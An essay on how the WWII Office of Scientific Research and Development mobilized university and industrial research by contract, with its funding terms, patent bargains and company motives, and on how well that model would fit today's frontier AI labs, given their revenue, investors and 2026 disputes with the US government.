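# Wartime research contracts and commercial AI labs: how far the OSRD comparison holds

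## How the OSRD mobilized science by contract

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the US government agency that ran civilian research for the military during the Second World War. Its contractors worked on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs, the early stages of the atomic bomb, and the proximity fuze, a radio set that fit inside a shell and exploded it near its target. The OSRD signed contracts with universities and companies and did little of the research itself. The contractors used their own employees, usually worked in their own laboratories, and were free to turn contracts down.

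Some people now want the US government to mobilize artificial intelligence in a similar way if a war or a great-power crisis comes. They have in mind the frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Whether a method from 1940 would work on these companies depends on what the method was. Most people know little about it; they remember the Manhattan Project but have never heard of the agency that started the work on the bomb.

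### From six bullet points to an agency

In 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had recently left the vice presidency of MIT to run the Carnegie Institution of Washington, thought this would be disastrous in a war. He also chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body that had its own wind tunnels and placed a few research contracts with universities. He wanted a similar body for every other kind of weapon.

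The fall of France gave Bush his opportunity. According to Carnegie Science, the current name of Bush's institution, the document he took to President Franklin Roosevelt on June 12, 1940 had six bullet points, and Roosevelt approved it in ten minutes. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) formally came into existence on June 27. Some people complained that a small group of scientists had made an "end run" to get money and authority for new weapons. Bush later agreed that this was exactly what had happened.

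The committee had eight members: Bush, the presidents of MIT and Harvard, the head of Bell Labs, a Caltech physicist, the patent commissioner, and an officer each from the Army and the Navy. At its first meeting, on July 2, it decided to contract research out. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this a radical move for its time. Earlier plans for large-scale federal support of science had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers needed someone to account for the money. Even James Conant, the president of Harvard, had at first expected government laboratories staffed by scientists in uniform, as in the First World War.

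*Scientists Against Time*, the OSRD's official history (Baxter, 1968), gives mostly staffing reasons for using contracts instead of building those laboratories. Few outstanding scientists took government jobs in peacetime, since universities and industry offered better pay and more freedom. The military's existing laboratories were likely to be overwhelmed by routine testing as soon as war broke out. Contracts let scientists work in the laboratories they already had, and university presidents liked them because they kept their staff. The committee approached universities before companies because it saw that industry would soon receive enormous orders for weapons.

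Baxter was the agency's own historian, and Bush wrote the book's foreword. Gross and Sampat warn that the participants who wrote these histories had their own policies to promote, so the book's contrast between free American science and bungling German regimentation should probably be discounted a little. The argument about time is harder to discount because it relies on the fact that existing laboratories could start in weeks and needs no theory about freedom and creativity.

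Some projects moved scientists away from their home institutions, despite the preference for leaving them there. Radar work required physicists and engineers in one place, so the NDRC contracted with MIT to set up the Radiation Laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people. Chemists eventually gathered in central laboratories too. Universities still ran these large new institutions under contract.

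Within a year the NDRC had started more than 200 contracts. But it could do research and not the development that turns a result into a usable device, and nobody was managing military medicine (Kline and Dexter, *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, 2016). On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt created the OSRD to fill both gaps, with Bush as its director. The new agency absorbed the NDRC, added a Committee on Medical Research, and drew its money from Congress instead of the president's discretionary funds.

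Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941) made the OSRD the center for mobilizing the nation's scientific personnel and resources, but gave it much narrower powers than that role suggests. Under the order, the director "may enter into contracts and agreements" with individuals, institutions and industrial organizations. The order did not let Bush requisition a laboratory, assign a scientist to a project or compel a company to accept a project.

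### One contract from start to finish

A typical NDRC project began in a section, a small group of civilian specialists who met regularly with military officers. On October 3, 1940, for instance, attendees at a chemistry division meeting learned that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in aviators' breathing equipment. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had come from Caltech for the meeting, spent several days considering what distinguishes oxygen from other common gases and settled on its response to a magnetic field. He designed an instrument around that property, and Caltech developed it under an NDRC contract.

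Before a contract was issued, the section wrote a proposal listing possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The full committee voted on these proposals at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the matter was urgent. In medical research, laboratories submitted their own proposals instead, and committees of outside doctors and scientists gave each one a letter grade.

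In the summer of 1940, the NDRC wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their staff and facilities, then asked fifty of the strongest for more detail. It used the answers as a catalog for finding contractors, which was so useful that people called it "the Bible". The NDRC's sections favored whoever could do the work well and quickly with the fewest new people, buildings and machines. They gave less weight to cost and to spreading the money fairly around the country.

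Work then began on a letter of intent, and the formal contract could take weeks or months to arrive. MIT's radar researchers started on November 10, 1940, several months before MIT and the government finalized the contract. In July 1941 Bush sent a letter authorizing a version of the oxygen meter for the Navy's rebreathers, with a $4,250 contract to follow. By mid-February 1942 the work was three-quarters done, and Caltech was still asking Washington for the contract.

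This required a good deal of trust from the contractor. When Congress was late with its appropriations in July 1941, MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to half a million dollars in salaries at the Radiation Laboratory, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another half million. Congress soon produced the money, but the arrangement's famous speed came partly from letting contractors carry the risk temporarily.

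Under an OSRD contract, the contractor agreed only to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. The NDRC described the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers, which Bush called "giving a man his head". Gross and Sampat quote a description of the arrangement as part contract and part grant, which seems right, since the government was buying research effort and could not specify the result in advance. The government protected itself by keeping contracts short, often six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. The OSRD could therefore drop a disappointing project without having to prove a breach of contract.

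The OSRD paid contractors on a "no profit, no loss" basis, usually called cost reimbursement. The government covered the cost of the work, including a share of the contractor's overhead (buildings, heating, administration and so on), but added no profit. Working out the true overhead of every project would have taken far too long, so the OSRD used flat rates. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, report these as 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms, but it is unclear from these figures which costs the percentages were applied to.

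For indirect costs, the OSRD paid universities half of the salaries on their contracts, according to *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a brief from the think tank IFP. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) also gives salaries as the base. IFP says firms got a higher rate, 100 percent, because the government expected them to pay taxes. For a project with $10,000 in salaries and $5,000 in materials, a university would receive $20,000 in all. A firm would receive $25,000 if its rate also applied to salaries, as it presumably did.

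Gross and Sampat call these terms generous, and for some contractors they were. A flat rate overpays institutions with low overhead and underpays those with high overhead, as officials knew during the war. A formula based on salaries also suits research whose main expense is people, but it would fit badly where most of the money goes to compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI companies use to train and run their models).

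The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, a newspaper account from March 1944, gives the working assumption behind having companies do research at cost, which was that a firm should make its money from the production that followed. Several companies refused to sign the NDRC's first contracts because these let the government decide who would own any inventions, and the NDRC rewrote the clause. Companies could therefore decline a contract in practice, at least if they had something the government wanted.

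Contractors' employees also stayed outside the government, sometimes to their disadvantage. In June 1942 two Navy blimps collided off New Jersey during an OSRD test of underwater flares, killing twelve men, five of them scientists. Kline and Dexter found that the law compensating federal employees did not cover scientists whom universities employed and paid. Four of the families received help only through a special act, which Roosevelt signed in March 1944.

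### How large it became

When Bush suggested in June 1940 that the new committee might spend $5 million in its first year, some of those present thought the figure very high. It spent $6.2 million in 1940-41, $39.6 million the next year, and $142.5 million in 1942-43, 23 times the first year's total. Gross and Sampat calculate that by the middle of 1946 the OSRD had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. That is over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and between ten and a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously been investing in research.

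The average contract was a little over $200,000, but the average is a poor guide because spending varied so widely. Work on the Navy's oxygen meter cost $4,250, while spending on radar had reached $28 million by April 1943.

The OSRD itself stayed small. At its peak it had about 850 full-time paid employees, with several hundred more people working part-time or without pay. The Harvard Crimson reported about 1,100 contracts in force in March 1944, with some 205 industrial organizations and 124 academic institutions, so there was less than one full-time employee per contract. The agency could work this way because contractors supplied their own managers, payrolls, buildings and researchers. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists.

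Contractors took OSRD work partly out of patriotism, and the same contracts might have attracted fewer takers in a less popular war. Laboratories were free to refuse a contract, but their young physicists could be drafted. The United States conscripted more than ten million men, and the OSRD had an office that dealt with draft deferments for its contractors' staff.

### The proposals for AI

People who want a crash research program usually ask for a new Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat (2023) found such calls for COVID-19 vaccines, climate technology and cancer research, and thought that the OSRD, which ran dozens of programs at once, was sometimes the better model. They also saw limits to extending it, including a fractured political environment and problems that have no single customer like the wartime military.

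The best-known proposals for AI follow the same pattern. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would eventually run a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across intellectual work. The project might come about through defense contracting, or through a joint venture between the AI labs, the large cloud companies and the government, which the labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks). Aschenbrenner did not expect outright nationalization. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It suggested multiyear contracting authority, with funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and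 the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies that AI depends on.

Few proposals seem to appeal to the OSRD by name, which is a pity, because a program built on contracts with several private companies looks at least as much like Bush's agency as like the Manhattan Project. The Army also used contractors for the Manhattan Project, but a general ran the whole effort. The Commission's version combines OSRD-style contracts with the power to put government orders ahead of other orders, a power the OSRD's founding order did not contain. Aschenbrenner's quotation marks raise a related doubt about whether a company that agrees because it expects to be forced if it refuses has made a contract in Bush's sense.

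The three options differ in what a company can refuse. Contract mobilization means getting research or services for a war through agreements that the supplier is free to decline. An AI lab might agree to build a military planning system or rent out part of its compute, agree only on certain conditions, or refuse.

A company that receives a priority order from the government, also called a rated order, must fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. The company is paid and keeps its property. In the United States, the main law authorizing these orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950.

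Direct control goes further and gives the government power over the firm's facilities, models or releases. Seizing a data center or taking ownership of the company would count. Requiring a lab to get official approval before it releases a model would also count, even if the lab's owners and managers stayed the same.

In the 1940s, the US government used more than one of these at once. The OSRD transferred its uranium contracts to the Army in 1943. Its medical committee persuaded reluctant drug companies to work on penicillin, then went to the War Production Board, the agency in charge of industrial mobilization, to get the companies the equipment they needed.

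## What universities and companies had at stake in the 1940s

The universities that worked for the OSRD had little to lose, since they had no products or investors, but the companies generally did have something at stake. This weakens a common-sense objection to comparing the OSRD with today's AI labs, which is that its contractors were mostly universities and agreed to work at cost because they had nothing to lose. The OSRD's spending figures make the objection look stronger than it is.

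### Where the research money went

Gross and Sampat compiled the OSRD's contracts from its records in the National Archives and ranked the contractors by how much money the agency committed to each. The percentages are shares of all OSRD research spending.

| University | $ million | Share | Company | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 106.8 | 23.1% | Western Electric | 15.2 | 3.3% |
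| Caltech | 76.6 | 16.6% | General Electric | 7.6 | 1.6% |
| Harvard | 29.1 | 6.3% | Radio Corporation of America (RCA) | 6.0 | 1.3% |
| Columbia | 27.1 | 5.9% | DuPont | 5.4 | 1.2% |
| University of California | 14.6 | 3.2% | Monsanto | 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Johns Hopkins | 10.8 | 2.3% | Eastman Kodak | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| George Washington | 6.9 | 1.5% | Zenith Radio | 4.2 | 0.9% |
| Chicago | 5.7 | 1.2% | Westinghouse | 3.9 | 0.8% |
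| Princeton | 3.6 | 0.8% | Remington Rand | 3.7 | 0.8% |
| Pennsylvania | 2.9 | 0.6% | Sylvania | 3.1 | 0.7% |
| Top ten | 284.0 | 61.5% | Top ten | 57.8 | 12.5% |

The ten universities received about five times as much as the ten companies, and MIT alone received nearly twice as much as all ten companies together.

Two programs explain much of the gap between what universities and companies received. Radar research at the Radiation Laboratory accounted for 94 percent of MIT's contract money, and research on rockets and guided missiles for 95 percent of Caltech's. Without these programs, the universities' total falls from $284 million to about $111 million, a little under twice the companies' total. Companies received less money but outnumbered academic institutions among the contractors.

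A bigger problem is that the table counts only what the OSRD paid for research. It leaves out the radar sets companies made for the Navy, the penicillin work they paid for themselves, and the drugs they sent to the government for testing without signing anything. Companies had the most at stake in these activities.

### Why universities said yes

Universities badly needed money for research. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) reports that little of it came from the federal government, and that by the Depression research had become so expensive that private donors struggled to support it. A few enterprising people had started looking for federal sponsors before the war. The OSRD then offered universities larger sums than they had ever received. MIT's radar contracts were far larger than its academic budget, according to the encyclopedia entry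 *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

Working at cost also affected universities and companies differently. A university that recovered its salaries and a share of its heating bill was financially about where it had been before, but a company on the same terms lost the profit its researchers would otherwise have made for it. Economists call this an opportunity cost, meaning what a contractor gives up by doing government work instead of its own. Universities had opportunity costs too, since professors put aside their own research, but that research did not earn profits for shareholders.

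Some scientists and universities worried more about bureaucrats than about money. The OSRD's loose contracts, which let researchers choose their methods, must have eased that worry. Universities were also fairly relaxed about who owned inventions. They let the government own those from the big central laboratories, where it had paid for nearly everything, and many medical researchers disapproved of patents anyway.

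The draft gave scientists a more personal reason to take part. Frank Jewett, the head of Bell Labs and a member of Bush's committee, described in the magazine Engineering and Science early discussions about keeping technical men in their own fields and out of combat units where men with less training could serve equally well. An office in Washington handled deferments for young physicists on OSRD contracts, but not for those who carried on with peacetime research. It is hard to know how many people this swayed.

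The war itself was also a motive. Conant, the Harvard president who helped run the agency, later wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle". That was surely true by 1943, but it cannot explain the early recruiting, since most of the country's top physicists were already involved before Pearl Harbor. Gross and Sampat note that the committee members found their first recruits largely through their personal networks. It was hard to refuse a trusted colleague's request to work on a problem that might decide the war, especially when the request came with funding.

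Wartime research greatly benefited the places that did it. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) found decades of growth in inventions, new companies and jobs in regions with a lot of OSRD work, including the area around Boston and what became Silicon Valley. Nobody could have counted on this growth in 1940, so it probably had little to do with why universities agreed to do the research.

### The companies that refused

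The companies that turned down the NDRC's first contracts had a good reason, which Irvin Stewart, the OSRD's executive secretary, explained in a passage quoted by Gross and Sampat. The committee wanted companies to take their best researchers off company projects and assign them, without profit, to work the government chose. Much of this work was close to what the companies already did. They had spent years and large amounts of their own money building the know-how for it, and might well have made some of the same inventions later on their own.

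Suppose a radio manufacturer had spent ten years improving its vacuum tubes, and the NDRC wanted a small modification so that a tube could survive inside an artillery shell. Under the first contract terms, the government alone would decide who owned the result. It could license the invention to the manufacturer's competitors and refuse a license to the manufacturer, which had done nearly all the work. The clause would matter little to a university physicist with no tubes to sell.

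After long negotiations the companies got first claim to patents on what they invented, and the government kept a free license for defense purposes only, though the NDRC had wanted one for all government purposes. The negotiations are fairly strong evidence that the contractors had a commercial stake, since a company with no commercial plans for its inventions would not have spent months arguing over patent rights. The terms also show how much bargaining power companies had with an agency that needed them and had no authority to compel them.

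Contractors did not always insist on owning their inventions. When the uranium research looked likely to lead to a bomb, Roosevelt told Bush to arrange for the government to own the inventions, and every uranium contractor agreed, even for work already done. But the leading uranium contractors were universities, so this is weak evidence of what companies would accept.

Companies stood to gain valuable patents. In a law journal article on federally funded research in general, David Lloyd Kreeger wrote that most of the resulting inventions went "into the coffers of private industry", while the government got only a nonexclusive license. Some companies may also have valued what their staff learned. Gross and Sampat mention anecdotal evidence that wartime research gave many participating firms skills and other advantages that lasted well beyond 1945.

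### Radar and the orders that followed

Radar was the OSRD's largest program and the one that led to the most industrial activity afterward. From the start of 1943, the agency authorized $104.5 million of contracts for radar and $26.3 million for countermeasures, the equipment for jamming or deceiving enemy radar. Adding the $28 million it had spent on radar by April 1943 gives just under $160 million. This total is rough and probably a little high, because the periods overlap by a few months.

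By 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion of radar and another $300 million of jamming equipment, according to Gross and Sampat. For every dollar the OSRD put into research, the military spent about twenty on equipment, most of it made by companies. The *MIT Radiation Laboratory* entry values the equipment designed at the laboratory at $1.3 billion, or 48 percent of all American radar procurement, which implies a slightly lower total for radar. The manufacturers sold this equipment, so MIT earned no profit on the sales.

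The same firms often held both research contracts and production orders. After Pearl Harbor the OSRD surveyed industrial facilities, thinking that a company doing the last stages of development might go on to manufacture the device. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope supplied components to the Radiation Laboratory and exchanged technical staff with it from the beginning. Later, a manufacturer would usually send engineers to MIT to learn about a new radar set and prepare the drawings, then build and test prototypes before setting up a production line. Six of the ten companies in the table made electrical or radio equipment, and they could afford to do some research at cost if it put them in a good position to win orders of this size.

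*Government Assistance to Invention and Research* (1959), by Congress's Legislative Reference Service, describes the same incentive. It lists the advantages to a company of doing government research, including "the inside track on substantial procurement contracts", early knowledge of possible commercial products, and a staff already familiar with the technology. By 1959 companies also had an assured profit on the research contract itself, which the OSRD had never paid. The other advantages were already available in 1941.

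Some companies were reluctant to take the orders. Few had the facilities and experience to make radar components, and most of those were busy with other war production. In his foreword to Baxter's history, Bush described the industrialists of the time as "wary of the abrupt changes that would wreck the mass production" at which America excelled. Frequent improvements to a radar set's design made it harder for a factory to produce thousands of identical sets.

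Radar companies also depended on the military, because in 1940 there was hardly any civilian market for microwave radar. AI labs already sell their main product to civilians, so the promise of later military orders would presumably tempt them less. This limits what we can learn about them from the radar companies.

### Penicillin, which companies developed with their own money

The drug companies are a closer parallel to commercial AI labs, because penicillin had obvious civilian uses. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mold inhibited the growth of bacteria, and ten years later an Oxford laboratory under Howard Florey and Ernest Chain purified the substance responsible. The laboratory could not make enough of it to test on people, and British drug companies could not help, so Florey went to the United States in 1941.

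The OSRD's medical committee backed two approaches to producing penicillin. Companies and a Department of Agriculture laboratory tried to grow the mold in much larger quantities, while chemists tried to work out the structure of the molecule so that they could make it without mold.

In late 1941, the committee brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to meetings with Bush and the Agriculture Department's researchers about producing penicillin from mold. The companies were reluctant. The committee showed them evidence that the drug worked, passed information between them, and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. It did not pay them to develop their production methods. Gross and Sampat report that the firms used their own money throughout, and give patriotism, reputation and competition as their motives.

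Penicillin was already a known molecule, so no company could hope for a strong patent on the drug, only for patents on ways of making it. But this also meant that a company that stayed out had no protection if its rivals learned to make penicillin cheaply. Good Science's *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination* quotes a conversation in which the board of Pfizer, a leader in fermentation, heard that "the yields are low, the isolation murder, the purification invites disaster". Pfizer went ahead anyway and opened a plant with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks on March 1, 1944.

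The committee did pay for clinical testing, which the companies needed. The companies gave the committee their first penicillin free and later sold it at cost. Hospitals then received the drug free in return for detailed reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients. The good results created demand from both the military and civilians.

Several leading companies were already trying to synthesize penicillin when the committee organized its program of nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. These companies did not need research money, so the committee gave them token contracts without funding, mainly to settle patent licenses and get them to exchange information. The spending table is therefore a poor measure of company involvement. Under the contracts, the OSRD could require the companies to license their patents to one another at reasonable royalties. *Technology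 transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, a 2024 article, describes the government as "forcing private companies to license penicillin-related patents" to it. "Forcing" seems too strong for companies that had signed contracts accepting such terms, though the article may be referring to other patents.

The whole medical program cost less than $25 million, which Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, compare to the cost of about four hours of American military operations. That was too little to equip an industry with factories. The War Production Board supplied materials, technical advice and some money, and the Defense Plant Corporation, a government body that financed war factories, helped with construction. The Board eventually recruited twenty companies.

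Some companies may have been slow to invest in fermentation because they feared that chemists would develop a cheap synthetic penicillin, which would have made their fermentation tanks worthless. The medical committee was coordinating the research that might produce it. Backing both approaches was sensible for the government, which only needed one to work, but it gave companies investing their own money another reason to wait.

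Chemists did not synthesize penicillin in time, but companies greatly increased the amount they produced from mold. In 1942 they were making about 40 million units a month, enough for about 40 patients at roughly a million units each. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion units, and the cost of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to less than $1. By 1944 the Army was receiving 85 percent of American output, according to HistoryNet, but civilians were clearly going to want far more than the remaining 15 percent after the war.

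Firms that took part in the committee's drug projects developed many new drugs over the next two decades. Gross and Sampat found that drug categories in which the committee had been active produced significantly more new drugs in the 1950s and 1960s. They do not attribute all of this growth to the war. The committee had picked companies that already had relevant skills, and some of them would have prospered anyway. Still, these companies seem to have had a commercial stake in the work.

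### Malaria and the companies that never signed

In the malaria program, many companies helped the government without becoming contractors. The Japanese capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of America's supply of quinine, the standard treatment. The best-known substitute was atabrine, a German drug that American companies had begun to make. It discolored the skin and upset the stomach, and soldiers disliked taking it. The medical committee therefore began searching for a better drug, which meant testing as many chemical compounds as it could get.

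Companies had compounds to offer, but a compound that killed malaria parasites could be valuable after the war. If a company disclosed what it was testing, its competitors could start work on something similar. The program therefore let companies submit compounds in confidence. The government's researchers tested them, and the companies kept their patents.

Many of these companies never signed a formal contract. The historian Leo Slater, whom Gross and Sampat cite, suggests that the patent terms may have deterred them, since OSRD medical contracts normally let the government own the inventions. William Mansfield Clark, who led the program, wanted to protect the companies' interests, while Bush and the chairman of the medical committee, A. N. Richards, wanted more disclosure. They disagreed throughout the war. Late in the war the OSRD applied the stricter patent terms to new industrial contracts,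 but there were few of them.

By the end, researchers had tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans, and the final survey covered compounds from over 100 firms and institutions. One result was chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war but came too late to be useful during it. The troops instead took atabrine, which researchers established in 1943 was safe and effective. General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his soldiers to use it.

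It is therefore hard to say whether the secrecy did any harm. More sharing might have produced chloroquine sooner, or it might have led companies to withhold their best compounds. But companies with something valuable could clearly help on their own terms and give up very little. An AI lab might do much the same by letting government researchers test a model without handing it over.

### DuPont's one-dollar fee

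The most famous example of a company working for almost no profit is DuPont's plutonium contract, which was with the Army rather than OSRD. In the fall of 1942, General Leslie Groves of the Army's Manhattan Project asked DuPont to produce plutonium. The company built and ran the enormous plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president at the time, did not quite claim that the fee was proof of patriotism.

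Carpenter gave his reasons more than fifteen years after the war in an oral history, Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*. He said it was unthinkable for an American company with DuPont's history to refuse, particularly if the Germans were working on the same problem, but that forgoing a profit was "not entirely unselfish on our part". Critics had accused DuPont of encouraging the First World War to sell its products, a charge Carpenter thought was silly but expected to hear again. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likewise attributes the fee to the company's sensitivity about its public image.

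DuPont worried even more about an accident at the plant. Nobody had made plutonium in quantity, and nobody was sure the chain reaction would stay under control. Carpenter recalled some 50,000 people at the site and plans to evacuate towns within about a hundred miles. DuPont insisted that the government take on all the risk, because an accident "could have wiped out the entire company". At DuPont's request, Bush wrote to Roosevelt to explain the arrangement. Roosevelt initialed the letter, and DuPont got a copy.

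In memoir extracts quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, Groves recalled that Carpenter wanted neither a fee nor patents. The contract included the one-dollar fee "for purely legal reasons", so the amount tells us little about the bargain. DuPont gave up the patents and a profit it did not want, and in return the government protected it from a loss it could not have survived.

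DuPont could also afford to do one job without profit, however large. It was already building and running several other large plants for the government, and much of the output of its commercial factories was going to the war effort. A smaller company with a single product might have found the same terms impossible.

Accounts differ on how much persuasion DuPont needed. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says that Groves's appeals failed and that Carpenter agreed only after a telephone call from Roosevelt. Carpenter remembered Groves and one of his colonels as practically the only people who dealt with the company at that stage, and he did not mention a call, though memories of this kind are unreliable after so long. There is little doubt that DuPont was reluctant. A 1943 memorandum between the company and the government also records its reluctance, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's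 *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*.

Carpenter said that DuPont "had really no alternative". He seems to have meant that refusing would have been indefensible, since he did not mention any threat to take over the company. DuPont was legally free to decline and used that freedom to get the terms it wanted, but it does not seem to have thought it could refuse. Its decision is therefore hard to classify as either agreement or compulsion.

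DuPont left Hanford soon after the war, but General Electric, which took over the plant, was "very anxious" to do so, in Carpenter's words. DuPont later agreed to build another atomic plant at the government's request, on the same terms as Hanford, though its new president, Crawford Greenewalt, said the company had not wanted the job. Time's *How to Make a Buck* gave the fear of being called a "merchant of death" as one reason for this reluctance.

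### Private partners and public oversight

These arrangements gave private institutions considerable influence over public money. The presidents of MIT and Harvard sat on Bush's committee, along with a Caltech physicist, and those three universities received more OSRD money than any others. Jewett, another member, ran Bell Labs, which belonged to the same telephone company as its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, the largest industrial contractor. Together these four contractors received 49 percent of the research money. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development* notes that Bush took no government salary and kept his paid post at the Carnegie Institution while it was eligible for contracts.

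The choice of MIT does not prove favoritism, since it already had scientists who worked on microwaves and was close to both an airport and the sea, where they could test radar. The committee had put speed ahead of spreading the money around, and it expected complaints. Such arrangements would cause an uproar in peacetime, and even these drew some objections. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia and his allies wanted research money spread more widely after the war, with politicians and ordinary citizens helping to decide how the government spent it. Critics also objected that the OSRD had given away rights to inventions that taxpayers had paid for.

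In December 1945, Bush replied to Kilgore with a description of the research contract, which Owens reproduces. Bush wrote that such a contract could not contain specifications, go out to competitive bidding, or restrict the methods of research. The contractor got paid whether or not the problem was solved. Bush meant this as a defense, and it is hard to fault as an account of research. But specifications, competitive bidding, control over methods, and payment for results are also the usual ways a government checks what it is getting for its money, and Bush was explaining why none of them would work.

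Bush distrusted big government and disliked what he called the New Deal urge for "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight". He therefore managed research from Washington and left private contractors to carry it out. This made it possible to mobilize very quickly. Owens argues that it also encouraged partnerships between government and private institutions to multiply without anyone controlling them, and that this is why the civilian oversight Bush wanted after the war failed.

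The case for Bush is that relying on private interests worked. Owens cites the historian R. J. Overy, who thought the United States and Britain mobilized their industries better than the other powers partly because they acknowledged the self-interest of companies. The War Industries Board, which tried to organize American industry in the First World War, also depended on private elites, but it had little more than advisory power and achieved much less. It also started late in a much shorter war, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

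Bush had hoped a single civilian agency would take charge of government research after the war. While Congress debated the idea for five years, the military services took over weapons research, the new Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear research, and the National Institutes of Health took over the medical contracts.

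## Revenue, investors and the price of diverting an AI company

The OSRD had the most influence where it supplied most of the money, as it did at MIT. Frontier AI labs get much more money from customers and investors than any government research contract has offered them, so public money should matter less to them than it did to wartime universities. It may still matter a good deal to a lab whose investors are reluctant to provide more.

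### Government money as a share of income

The OSRD committed $106.8 million to MIT over about five years, or roughly $21 million a year. Before the war, MIT's entire budget was a few million dollars a year. If that budget was roughly $4 million, the OSRD contracts were worth about five times as much per year. Even if it was $8 million, they were worth more than twice as much.

The Pentagon's offers to AI labs have been tiny by comparison. In 2025 it made agreements worth at most $200 million each with several of them, including Anthropic. By May 2026 Anthropic had a run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's award was about 0.4 percent of that, or less if the Pentagon spread the money over several years or never spent all of it. Anthropic has grown since then, and at its third-quarter pace it takes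 in $200 million in about 26 hours. To matter as much to Anthropic as OSRD money did to MIT, the government's offer would have to be something like $340 billion a year.

MIT is an extreme case, and a company is a fairer comparison. General Electric had sales of about $400 million in 1940, and its OSRD contracts averaged about $1.5 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of its 1940 sales. Research money therefore probably mattered less to the big industrial firms than the production orders they hoped would follow.

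Anthropic has already shown that it can do without most of its federal business. In February 2026, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. It might have grown faster without the order, and agencies did not all leave at once, but federal purchases must have been a small part of its sales.

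The government can do much more damage by stopping a lab from selling to other customers. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar actions in future, and that the company "may experience material revenue losses" from the February order and the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the political risks. In Roytburg (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, the cloud analyst David Linthicum suggests that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear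 of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. The OSRD did not have this kind of financial influence, which has little to do with contracts.

### What the labs earn and spend

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to go public, and added its third-quarter results on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employee donations.

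Most of Anthropic's net loss was an accounting adjustment. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that loss, $94 billion came from notes that convert into shares, which Anthropic had used to borrow money. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and the increase counted as a loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, calls the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion and notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

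By the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It then raised about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering and another $26.0 billion from seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19.

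Anthropic needs this money because it has promised to spend even more. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in the October filing. The November version lists $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

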